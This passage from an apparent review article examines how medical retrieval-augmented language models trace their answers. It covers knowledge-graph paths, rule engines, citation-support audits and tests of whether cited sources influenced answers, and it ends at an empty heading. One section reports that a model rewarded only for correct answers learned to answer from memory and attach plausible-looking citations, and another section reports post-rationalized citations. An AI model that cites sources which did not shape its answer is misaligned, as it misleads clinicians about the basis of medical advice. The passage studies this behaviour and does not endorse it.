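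Graphs can also be worse than text search at finding evidence. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, compared the two at the Mayo Clinic on 250 questions about recovery from surgery. Three clinicians graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Accuracy was 56.0% with the graph alone, 94.8% with text retrieval alone and 96.8% with both, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The researchers built the graph from the same document that the text search used and did not link it to UMLS or SNOMED CT, so a better graph might have done better. For 112 of the 250 questions, the combined system fell back on the text system's answer, so a graph path shown beside that answer would not have explained it.

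It can also be unclear where a triple came from. *ReGraM* (2026) prompts the model to answer only from verified facts when the graph supplies at least ten. When the graph supplies too few, the model writes triples itself. Stored and generated triples look the same, so readers need a label to tell them apart.

### Checking claims and training on paths

*KGARevion* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the graph to check what the model proposes. The model proposes triples from its own knowledge, and a version of the model trained on the graph labels each one true or false. The system revises triples labeled false and answers from the rest. On the licensing-exam questions, Llama-3-8B scored 56.6% alone and 52.8% when it wrote triples without a check. Checking raised the score to 59.4%, and up to three rounds of revision raised it to 62.8%. Across all the datasets, the system added 6 to 7 points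 for two small Llama models but only 2 for GPT-4-Turbo.

The trace from this system is a list of triples. "True" means only that the trained checker predicted the triple was correct, and the triple may not be in the graph. If the software can't find one of the triple's entities in the graph, it keeps the triple because the graph may be incomplete. This avoids discarding correct facts, but it also lets through invented claims about entities the graph doesn't cover.

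FAITH, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, handles unknown entities the opposite way. GPT-4o splits a finished answer into claims, and the software matches their entities to UMLS. It marks claims it can't match as unverifiable and leaves them out of the score. For the others it finds the shortest path between the two entities and computes, in simplified form:

claim score = similarity of relations ÷ cost of the path

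The similarity is the average cosine between the claim's relation and each relation on the path. The penalty rises with every extra step, and rises more when the path runs through very general concepts or relations that rarely occur near the claimed one. An answer's score is the average over its scored claims.

Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 questions, and FAITH's scores correlated at 0.696 with their ratings. In 83.6% of the flawed answers, the claim that clinicians considered most wrong was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims. The score is therefore useful for deciding which claims to review first. It would probably miss a wrong dose, though, because "Apixaban prevents stroke in atrial fibrillation" gets the same score whether the answer recommends 2.5 mg or 5 mg.

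Developers can also train a model on reasoning built from graph paths. For *MedReason*, GPT-4o turned the paths into written explanations, and the developers kept the 32,682 explanations from which GPT-4o could recover the right answer. Training on these raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on eight benchmarks from 45.8% to 51.2%. Training on an earlier set, written by GPT-4o without a graph, raised it to 49.9%. The two sets differ in size and in their questions, so the graph may not account for the 1.3-point difference. But the choice of paths does matter. *KARMA* (2026) reports 54.1% accuracy on the licensing-exam questions after training on selected paths and 38.1% after training on random ones.

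The trained *MedReason* model begins its answers with a section titled "Finding Reasoning Paths". The model generates these paths from its weights, like the rest of the answer, without looking anything up, so they are a chain of thought formatted as a graph search.

### Letting rules draw the conclusion

In a hybrid design, the language model reads the patient's record and ordinary software makes the decision. The apixaban label's dosing rule for atrial fibrillation makes a short (constructed) program:

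count = (age ≥ 80) + (weight ≤ 60 kg) + (creatinine ≥ 1.5 mg/dL)

dose = 2.5 mg twice daily if count ≥ 2, otherwise 5 mg twice daily

Each condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The 84-year-old woman scores 3 and gets 2.5 mg. The 76-year-old in the earlier example meets only the creatinine condition, so she scores 1 and gets 5 mg. The trace consists of the three values, the rule and the count, and it is faithful because the software used nothing else to calculate the dose. An auditor can apply the rule to the same values and get the same result.

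*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested MedDEx, a system that divides the work between a language model and a rule engine, on 1,000 lung cancer cases. The language model fills in a fixed list of facts about the patient. The rule engine works out the cancer's stage and follows the guideline's branches to one of nine treatment scenarios. The model then writes a plan using only the guidance for that scenario. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the rules as code, which the researchers reviewed and froze before testing.

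To isolate the decision step, the researchers gave the rule engine and a language model the same patient facts and the correct stage. They measured how often each chose the scenario that matched the clinicians' actual plan.

| Method of choosing the scenario | All cases | Metastatic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 4.9% |
| Model with the guideline's entry rules added | 59.5% | 49.1% |
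| Model with chain of thought added | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| Model with nine worked examples added | 35.4% | 11.0% |
| Rule engine | 79.9% | 86.8% |

Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the gap may be much smaller for a current frontier model. The advantage in traceability doesn't depend on the model's size, since even a very accurate model can write an explanation that doesn't match how it produced its answer.

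The rules depend on the facts they receive. Agreement was 67.0% when the rule engine used facts and stages from MedDEx's own reading of the records, but fell to 24.7% when it used a free-text summary and a stage predicted by the model. Even the full system identified the exact stage in only 26.9% of the English cases with the same model, so the rules apparently often reached the clinicians' scenario from a wrong stage. A reader could catch that error by comparing the listed stage with the record, but not by looking only at the conclusion. In the apixaban example, one misread value wouldn't change the 84-year-old's dose because she would still meet two criteria, but it could double the dose for a patient who meets exactly two.

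Sim and Chen propose two hybrid frameworks that they describe as conceptual and have not tested. In the simpler one, a language model turns clinical text into a table, and a tree-based method such as a random forest learns to predict the diagnosis from it. Researchers would then extract readable decision rules from the trees. These rules would describe patterns in past patients, which may differ from what a guideline recommends. A forest of hundreds of trees is also much harder to read than a single tree. Sim and Chen acknowledge that the table may lose detail from the text.

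Their other framework is closer to MedDEx. A language model extracts diagnostic rules from clinical guidelines, and a symbolic solver (a program that applies logical rules) combines them with the patient's facts to reach a diagnosis. The user would see the solver's chain of inferences alongside the model's chain of thought and attention weights. Only the solver's chain is certain to show how the system reached the diagnosis. If the model misread the guideline, the solver would correctly apply a wrong rule, so someone still has to check the rules against the guideline.

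Some newer hybrids give up part of this advantage. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes turning guideline recommendations into decision trees and then into Python functions, but its developers use the functions to train a language model, so the decision again depends on the model's weights. In *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a language model writes out the proof tree for each diagnosis from the rules and facts. A log directly from the rule engine would be safer, because a model can miscopy a proof.

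### Where graphs and rules go wrong

If a system links an entity to the wrong entry in a knowledge graph, the resulting path may not describe the patient, even if each link in it is correct. The *MedReason* pipeline, for example, linked "bilateral optic disc swelling" to the broader entry "Abnormality of the optic disc". Swelling in both eyes can be a sign of dangerous pressure in the skull, but the broader entry also covers conditions unrelated to pressure.

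Graphs also have gaps and errors. FAITH performed worse when Zhou and colleagues deleted a random 20% of UMLS concepts or added false links. A mismatch with a graph doesn't prove that a model is wrong. In *MedG–KRP*, Rosenbaum, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had three models draw graphs of the causes and effects of 20 conditions. Medical students rated GPT-4's graphs the best, but those graphs agreed least with BIOS, a large biomedical graph.

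Keeping a graph current is expensive, and *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* warns that graphs may lag behind clinical knowledge. Some outdated links are hard to recognize. "Andexanet alfa reverses apixaban" is still pharmacologically true, but it misleads an American doctor now that US sales have ended. The graph would need a separate fact about availability, with a country and a date.

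Many links in knowledge graphs record only that two things occur together. Sim and Chen mention the association between paracetamol and wheezing in children, which viral infections might explain, since a sick child may both wheeze and take paracetamol. If the link is labelled only "associated", a model can easily write that one causes the other, and the graph path shown beside the answer will seem to confirm it.

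Triples also leave out the patient's circumstances. The triple "Apixaban treats atrial fibrillation" can't include a creatinine clearance of 20 mL/min or the Australian limit of 25. Rules can include such conditions, but only if the guideline states them precisely. *MedGuideX* discards recommendations that it can't express as a condition and an action. It would probably discard advice to weigh a patient's frailty against her risk of stroke, so a rule engine may omit the hardest part of a decision.

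### Do clinicians find these traces more useful?

There is little evidence that they do. In the most relevant study, Wu, Deng and colleagues showed doctors in seven specialties pairs of written explanations, one built from graph paths and one that GPT-4o had written without a graph. Doctors in every specialty preferred the explanations built from graph paths, and the gastroenterologists chose them every time. However, the doctors were judging accuracy and clarity, and neither explanation came with a cited passage. The clinicians at the Mayo Clinic graded answers without comparing traces, and those who worked with Zhou and colleagues rated answers and marked wrong claims.

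None of these studies gave clinicians the same answer with a graph path in one version and a cited passage in the other. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) also found that researchers evaluate text and graph systems so differently that their results are hard to compare. A doctor with one minute would probably find the dosing paragraph of the apixaban label easier to use than a graph path. A list of the three values and the rule might be easier still, but both comparisons need testing.

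## Checking that citations support the claims

Checking whether a passage supports the sentence that cites it requires only the answer and its sources. Even a short answer can contain five claims and three references, so checking by hand is slow, and researchers have automated most of the work.

### Auditing an answer step by step

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models with SourceCheckup, the best-known medical audit, in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. A preprint of the same project, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), describes each step in detail.

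The audit starts by splitting the answer into separate statements. SourceCheckup uses GPT-4 for this. "Apixaban suits her level of kidney function, and the dose is 2.5 mg twice daily" becomes two statements, because a source might support only one of them. A doctor compared 330 such statements with the 72 answers they came from and found that all 330 were in the answers, but that GPT-4 had missed six others. Splitting can also remove a condition. If "in atrial fibrillation" is left out of the statement about the dose, the apixaban label's paragraph on preventing repeat clots will seem to support it.

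Next, the auditor confirms that each reference exists. SourceCheckup requests every web address and counts it as valid if the site returns a page with text. In January 2024, models without web access produced valid addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. An internet archive held copies of at most 6.5% of the failed addresses sampled from each model, so the models had probably invented most of them. GPT-4 with web search didn't have this problem. But in a chatbot audit described by Epocrates, a medical reference service, the median reference was only 40% complete and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. According to ScienceAlert, the researchers used free versions from February 2025 and prompts whose wording probably raised the error rate.

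The main test is whether the statement follows from the source's text without added facts (entailment). Many answers list their links at the end, so it is unclear which link belongs to which sentence. SourceCheckup therefore has a model compare every statement with every source, and counts a statement as supported if at least one source supports it. This rule is lenient because one mistaken "supported" verdict is enough to pass a statement, and irrelevant links carry no penalty. However, it fails statements that need two sources together.

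Two scores come out of the audit:

Statement-level support = statements that at least one source supports ÷ all statements

Answer-level support = answers in which every statement has support ÷ all answers

Some auditors add a middle grade, partial support. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* uses it for a source that backs only the broader topic, or only some of the claims attached to it. Its reviewers judged web pages as they stood on the day of the review. Pages change, so auditors should save a copy if they want others to be able to repeat the check.

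A source can also support a claim but be wrong for the patient, as the Australian product information would be for someone in Ohio. SourceCheckup doesn't test for this. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats a source's suitability as a separate question, which depends on the source's date, study design, population and authority.

### Citation precision and recall

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, use two measures that separate missing support from useless citations. A judge decides whether a source supports a statement fully, partly or not at all. Then:

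Citation recall = statements that their citations, taken together, fully support ÷ all statements

Citation precision = citations that at least partly support their statement ÷ all citations

A constructed answer about the 84-year-old woman shows how they differ.

| Statement | Citations | Full support? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who meet two of the three criteria take 2.5 mg twice daily | The label's dosing section; a study of heart surgery | Yes | 1 of 2 |
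| The kidneys clear about 27% of apixaban and 80% of dabigatran | A passage that gives only apixaban's figure | No | 1 of 1 |
| An antidote is available | None | No | – |

One statement of three has full support, so recall is 33%. Two citations of three help, so precision is 67%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.44. A system can raise its recall by attaching ten references to every sentence, but its precision will usually fall, and a doctor with one minute won't find the relevant one. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o had low precision, with fewer than half of the retrieved passages it cited being relevant.

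### How often the citations fail

In the published study, Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't support, and some sources contradicted the response. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement.

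These two figures for GPT-4o are hard to reconcile if each statement fails independently. With a 70% chance of support per statement, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

Five statements is a realistic length for an answer, since the 72 answers in the doctor's check averaged 4.6. About half of the observed answers were fully supported, so the unsupported statements are probably concentrated in the other half. Among 100 answers with five statements each, 150 of the 500 statements would lack support. If 50 answers contain none of these, the other 50 contain an average of three each. Differences in length could partly explain why so many answers are fully supported, because very short answers have fewer statements that could lack support. Even so, a doctor who finds one unsupported sentence has good reason to distrust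 the rest of that answer.

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so these rates may be out of date. The preprint reported almost the same two figures for the older GPT-4 with web search, which suggests that the newer model improved little, although the question sets differed. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reports a much lower rate for GPT-4o run as an agent that could search guidelines, drug information, PubMed and a knowledge graph. In that test, 8.8% of its claims lacked a citation or had citations that didn't entail them.

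The scoring in that test was stricter in one respect, because each claim had to be supported by its own citation, not just by any source in the answer. But the agent searched a prepared medical collection instead of the open web, had to number its citations, and answered benchmark questions. The setup therefore seems to affect the rate at least as much as the choice between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. None of these rates is for a frontier model from late 2026.

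### A language model as the judge

All of these support rates depend on a language model's verdicts. To check GPT-4 as a judge, Wu and colleagues had three doctors assess 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors GenAI and Erroneous Medical References* also reports this result. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is less affected by one doctor's mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single doctor's verdict.

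An error rate of 12% can also distort the totals. As a rough illustration, suppose the judge mislabels 12% of statements and is equally likely to err in either direction. If 24% of statements truly lacked support, the judge would report about 30%:

0.24 × 0.88 + 0.76 × 0.12 ≈ 0.30

The real errors may not be balanced like this, but a difference of a few points between two models could come from the judge.

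A newer judge, GPT-5.5, does slightly better. Chen and colleagues had two physicians check 300 cited claims, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them on 91.3%. Most disagreements involved a small medical inference. For example, one passage advised against a drug when eGFR, a measure of kidney function, was below 30, and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose adjustment. The physicians accepted 82% of such borderline inferences, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The stricter standard seems better for patients, who may not have the knowledge to make these inferences, though a cardiologist might find it pedantic.

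Good agreement in one test doesn't guarantee good agreement in another. *CiteCheck* (2025) is a Chinese dataset of knowledge questions that are not specifically medical, with real outputs from systems that retrieve documents. Leading models had only limited accuracy at telling which of its citations were supported. Anyone who uses a model judge on a new product should first have clinicians check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

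### Searching again after the answer

Asking the model for citations is the simplest way to get them, but it works badly without a search. When Wang and colleagues tried this, two small open models produced references that were wrong, invented or badly formatted. GPT-4o formatted its references well, but all of them dated from before 2018.

The researchers next had the models answer without citations, then used software to search PubMed for each statement and attach the top results. On yes-or-no biomedical questions, GPT-4o reached a citation recall of 79.7% and a precision of 81.0%, compared with 60.9% and 53.9% for Llama-3-8B. The references were now real, but the answers still came from the models' weights. If an answer gives an outdated dose, a search for that statement may well find an outdated paper that supports it.

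MedCite searches for documents both before and after the model writes its answer. It first retrieves documents for the question, which can include newer evidence, and the model writes its answer from them. It then searches again with the statements in the answer and attaches citations to them. This second search can find a source for a sentence that the first set of documents doesn't cover. The method improved citation recall by up to 47.39% and precision by up to 31.61% over existing methods. Those are the largest gains, so a typical gain is smaller. Doctors' judgments correlated well with the automatic scores.

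A source found in the second pass can support a sentence but cannot have influenced it, because the model had already written it.

Developers can also run the audit before the doctor sees the answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes software that checks each claim in a retrieval-based answer separately and corrects those that fail. Any mistakes the judge makes then end up in the answer.

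### Rewarding supported claims during training

Training can make citations worse. Chen and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to search and cite by having it imitate examples from stronger models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. One version was rewarded only for correct final answers, while another, MedAgent-R1, also had to support its claims.

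| Model | Correct answers | "Fabricated" claims | Evidence completeness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Reward for correct answers and supported claims | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o with the same search tools | 84.3% | 8.8% | 79.2 |

Chen and colleagues use "fabricated" in an unusual sense, for any claim that has no citation or that none of its cited passages entails. A true statement with no citation therefore counts as fabricated. The cited passages themselves are real, because the model retrieved them, so the 31.8% doesn't mean that the model invented a third of its sources.

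Rewarding a model only for its final answer does not encourage it to use the evidence carefully, because it can answer from its weights and add citations that look appropriate. Replacing the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones lowered MedAgent-R1's accuracy by 17 points but lowered the accuracy of the model trained with this reward by only 5, which suggests that the latter relied on the evidence much less.

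MedAgent-R1's reward closes this shortcut with a gate. A small separate model estimates the probability that each claim's citations entail it. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness score is the average of these probabilities. If even one claim falls short, the faithfulness score is −0.5 and a correct answer earns nothing. Leaving out two smaller terms, which reward relevant searches and discourage excessive ones, the reward is:

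reward = (1 if the answer is correct and every claim passes, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × faithfulness score

Suppose a correct answer has four claims that score 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60. The last one fails, so the reward is −0.25. If the model rewrites that claim to match its source and raises its score to 0.80, the reward rises to 1.44. A wrong answer with the same four supported claims would earn 0.44, so a well-supported wrong answer earns more than a correct one with a single unsupported claim. Accuracy did not suffer in these tests, although this ranking sounds dangerous in medicine.

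Without the gate, 12.8% of claims were fabricated, even though the reward still included the faithfulness score. Chen and colleagues also report that the full reward raised safety scores by 13.2 points compared with rewarding only correct answers, on 1,000 simulated consultations graded by GPT-5.5.

MedAgent-R1's training rewarded almost the same property that the fabrication rate measures, so some improvement was to be expected. But the researchers used a different model to judge the results, and physicians confirmed a large gap between the two trained versions. The completeness score, which compares the model's claims with a list written by physicians, also went up, which suggests that the model did not lower its fabrication rate just by making fewer claims. Chen and colleagues caution that the method can miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats. Even at a rate of 4.7%, about 21% of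 five-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim if failures were independent.

### Judging the tools that doctors use

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are commercial assistants that draw only on clinical sources, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. An audit of 4,979 references from OpenEvidence found no confirmed fabrications. The auditors didn't test whether the references supported the answers, so the result only concerns whether the references exist.

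Two comparisons from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether such tools beat general models. A *Nature Medicine* study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, ranked the general models higher. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, a preprint by Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), ranked OpenEvidence first on a question set called Real-POCQi. The details of the *Nature Medicine* study below come from its published *Peer Review File* and a news article, *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026).

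| | *Nature Medicine* study | Real-POCQi preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' questions | 100, from NYU Langone's internal GPT system | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Benchmark questions | MedQA and HealthBench | 187 from HealthBench |
| Physician graders | 12 | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
| Grading | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose between two answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
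| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Authors | Researchers at NYU Langone | University researchers with no affiliation to OpenEvidence |
| OpenEvidence's role | None reported | Helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians |

In the NYU study, physicians graded answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system wrote them. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, against 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Part of the gap may reflect style, since OpenEvidence scored 2.84 for clarity. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that a holistic ranking favors general models because they are more fluent.

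Feng and colleagues report a win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Physicians with no OpenEvidence account also preferred OpenEvidence, but by a smaller margin. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and its accuracy deficit disappeared when its answer was longer.

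Each study took its doctors' questions from users of the kind of tool that won. This could matter a lot if doctors ask different tools different things. Adam Rodman, a physician who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a hard case. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may reflect doctors choosing different tools for different questions.

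Different questions can't explain the whole disagreement, however, because both studies also used HealthBench. General models did better on it in the NYU study, where a panel of three AI models graded the answers. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians graded the HealthBench answers and preferred OpenEvidence, by 14.1 points for accuracy. The use of AI judges may not explain the reversal either, because when Feng and colleagues had three AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons on the Real-POCQi questions, the models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best. Other possible explanations include the scoring method and how the researchers accessed the clinical tools. The NYU team used a web browser, while Feng and colleagues had direct programmatic access to OpenEvidence.

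The AI judges were poor at ranking answers below first place. Feng and colleagues measured agreement with the physicians' rankings on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Gemini scored 0.467, Claude 0.267 and GPT-5.5, which strongly favored its own answers, −0.200. The three combined scored −0.067. Deciding whether a passage supports one sentence is a much narrower task than ranking whole answers, so the better results in the support audits don't justify using the same models to pick a product.

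#### The objections from each side

OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the NYU study. It argued that general models may have been trained on HealthBench and MedQA, a concern the journal's reviewers had also raised. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing tool and published the study after OpenEvidence refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the rules required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that outsiders couldn't reproduce the study, since the researchers had released only example questions from their set of 100.

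The contamination objection is strongest against the benchmark results. One reviewer added that OpenAI had created HealthBench and that an OpenAI model had originally graded the answers. In response, the researchers replaced that grader with the panel of three and added the 100 hospital questions, with physicians grading the answers. The models are unlikely to have trained on these questions, which came from the hospital's own system. Feng and colleagues also object to the hospital evaluation, because it used only 12 physicians and it is unclear whether they were assigned questions in their specialty.

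The preprint's main weakness is OpenEvidence's involvement. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Doctors who agree to a survey from an AI company may differ from those who ignore it. Feng and colleagues wrote the analysis plan in advance, analyzed the results without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings. Others can therefore check the analysis, but not how the selection of physicians affected the results. Feng and colleagues also gave the general models little prompting, and they note that tuned prompts might have improved those models' results.

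#### What the verifiability ratings measured

OpenEvidence also won on verifiability in the preprint, by 26.2 points. In the main analysis, however, the citations were hidden, so the physicians chose which answer seemed easier to verify from the text alone. Their agreement on this question was barely above chance, at 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and lower than on the other four questions.

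OpenEvidence's lead grew to 59.7 points among a separate group of 49 physicians who saw the citations. This is better evidence that its references look useful to doctors. But citation styles can reveal which product wrote an answer, and physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on five questions, which left little time to open the sources. The ratings therefore reflect how plausible the citations looked more than whether they supported the claims.

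The NYU study didn't compare citations, as one of its reviewers pointed out. A hospital choosing between these tools could do so by having clinicians check every claim in the answers to 100 of its own doctors' questions against the cited source. With five claims per answer and independent failures, a measured failure rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. If failures cluster within answers, as they seem to in SourceCheckup, the margin would be wider, and checking more answers would reduce it more than checking longer ones.

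## Testing whether the cited source shaped the answer

A source can support an answer without having influenced it, as the apixaban example showed. The model may produce the 84-year-old woman's dose from its weights and then cite the matching paragraph of the drug label, and the citation would still pass a support audit.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term post-rationalization for citing a document that did not shape the answer. They count a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained for retrieval, on general-knowledge questions, supplying five Wikipedia passages with each. They then took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and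 asked again. The added phrase alone does not support the claim, so citing that document suggests that the model was only matching words.

The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was chosen at random, and 57% of the time when it was a relevant passage the model had not cited before. The 57% is the rate for planted phrases in one 2024 model, although the paper's abstract wrongly presents it as the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalized. Some of the relevant passages may also have partly supported the statement before the researchers added anything.

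### Removing or altering a passage

A more direct test is to remove a passage and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, give the standard leave-one-out formula:

influence of passage i = log P(answer | question, all passages) − log P(answer | question, all passages except i)

The software feeds the original answer back into the model and reads the probability the model assigns to it, so the model doesn't have to write a new answer. The table shows three constructed cases for the answer "2.5 mg", with the influence score (in natural logarithms) in parentheses.

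| Removed from the prompt | Dose came from the label | Dose came from the weights | A hospital protocol repeats the label's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The label | 0.20 (1.39) | 0.76 (0.05) | 0.78 (0.03) |
| The protocol | – | – | 0.77 (0.04) |
| Both | – | – | 0.20 (1.39) |

In the first case, removing the label makes the answer a quarter as likely, so the label influenced it. In the second case, removing the label barely changes the probability.

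The result of removing the label depends on which words the software scores. "According to the label" becomes less likely without the label even if the dose came from the model's weights, so it is better to score the dose alone. But the dose can also follow from the model's own earlier text. If the model has already written that the patient meets three criteria and needs the lower dose, removing the label will seem to make no difference to "2.5 mg". An auditor should therefore start from the first sentence that uses the label's dosing rule.

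Many commercial products return text without probabilities. An auditor can still ask the question many times with the passage and many times without it, then compare how often each dose appears. A single rerun is weak evidence because answers vary by chance.

Altering a passage is most useful for predicting whether the model's answers will change when the real drug label does. For example, someone could change 2.5 mg to 1.25 mg in a test copy of the label. If the model then recommends 1.25 mg, the dose came from the passage. If it still recommends 2.5 mg, it may have ignored the passage, or read it and rejected a number that conflicted with what it had learned. Researchers can also swap in irrelevant passages, as Chen and colleagues did with MedAgent-R1.

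Scoring every passage takes one run of the model per passage, plus one with all the passages included. For a long context split into sentences, that can take far more computation than writing the answer did. Liu and colleagues made the test faster by reusing computation, scoring whole paragraphs before the sentences in the most influential ones, and substituting a smaller model from the same family. Together these shortcuts can make it more than 300 times faster, but the smaller model's scores only approximate those of the model that wrote the answer.

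### When two passages state the same fact

The last column of the table shows how leave-one-out can mislead. The label and the hospital protocol both contain the dosing rule, so removing either one still leaves the rule available to the model. Each passage therefore scores close to zero, and an auditor who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the dose came from the model's weights.

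This is likely to be common in medicine, where guidelines and reviews repeat the label. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in long non-medical documents such as financial reports. The researchers gave four models questions whose answers appeared in at least two places, along with the pages containing those answers. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers masked the location listed in the benchmark, but not when they masked every copy they had found. The exact rates are uncertain because each model contributed only 25 to 32 such answers, from a selected set.

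One remedy is to remove passages in random combinations. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) keeps or drops each sentence at random, records the probability of the original answer, and repeats this for at least 32 combinations. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the probability (on a logit scale) from which sentences were present, and pushes most of the weights to zero. The remaining weights are the influence scores. If two sentences state the same rule, about a quarter of the combinations lack both, so the method can detect that the rule mattered. But it divides the credit between them, and in Yuan and colleagues' test, the listed location received about a third of the score it received without copies.

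Shapley values, which average a passage's effect over every order of adding the passages, also divide credit between duplicate passages. They are practical only for a few documents, because even 16 passages have 65,536 combinations.

It is simpler to remove every copy of the rule at once, provided that someone can find them all. Yuan and colleagues' automatic search found only about half of the pages with copies, though masking what it found in the models' input still had 78% of the effect of masking every known copy. Even removing every copy can't show which one the model used, but that matters little for the woman's dose as long as the label and the protocol agree.

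ContextCite can also find the cause of a wrong answer. If the model took its dose from the paragraph about preventing repeat clots, a support audit would show only that the paragraph doesn't support the answer. ContextCite should give that paragraph a high score, so the developer could see what the model had misread.

### Looking for signs inside the model

Other methods use the model's internals. MIRAGE, a 2024 method by Qi and colleagues, links parts of an answer to retrieved documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as extending earlier translation work that compared a model's predictions with and without context.

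*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGLens, a method for detecting answers that contradict or go beyond the retrieved text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands, each ideally standing for one concept. The language model processes the question, the passages and the finished answer, and RAGLens records each feature's highest value in the answer. It keeps the features that best separate grounded from ungrounded answers in human-labeled examples, and adds up their contributions. One of these features responded to unsupported numbers and times, such as an age the source didn't mention.

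With Llama2-7B, RAGLens scored 0.84 and 0.88 on two benchmarks. The score is the chance that the detector rates an ungrounded answer as more suspicious than a grounded one. ReDeEP, an earlier detector that also uses internal signals, scored 0.75 and 0.79. RAGLens did not always transfer to new material. After training on one set of summaries, it scored 0.53 on a broader benchmark, barely better than guessing. A hospital should therefore test such a detector on its own documents before relying on it.

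Both detectors were judged on how well they predicted whether an answer agrees with its context, which is closer to support than to influence. If the model recalled 2.5 mg from its weights and the label happened to agree, even a perfect detector of ungrounded answers would not flag the answer. Some other methods address the choice between context and memory more directly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes work that finds features by contrasting retrieved context with internal knowledge, then uses them to change which one the model relies on.

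The main tests of ContextCite used Wikipedia articles and news, and the RAGLens and ReDeEP tests described above used general benchmarks. These scores are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on drug labels or patient records. Two studies from 2026 examine medical questions by adding false information to the prompt and following its effects.

### A misleading sentence in the prompt

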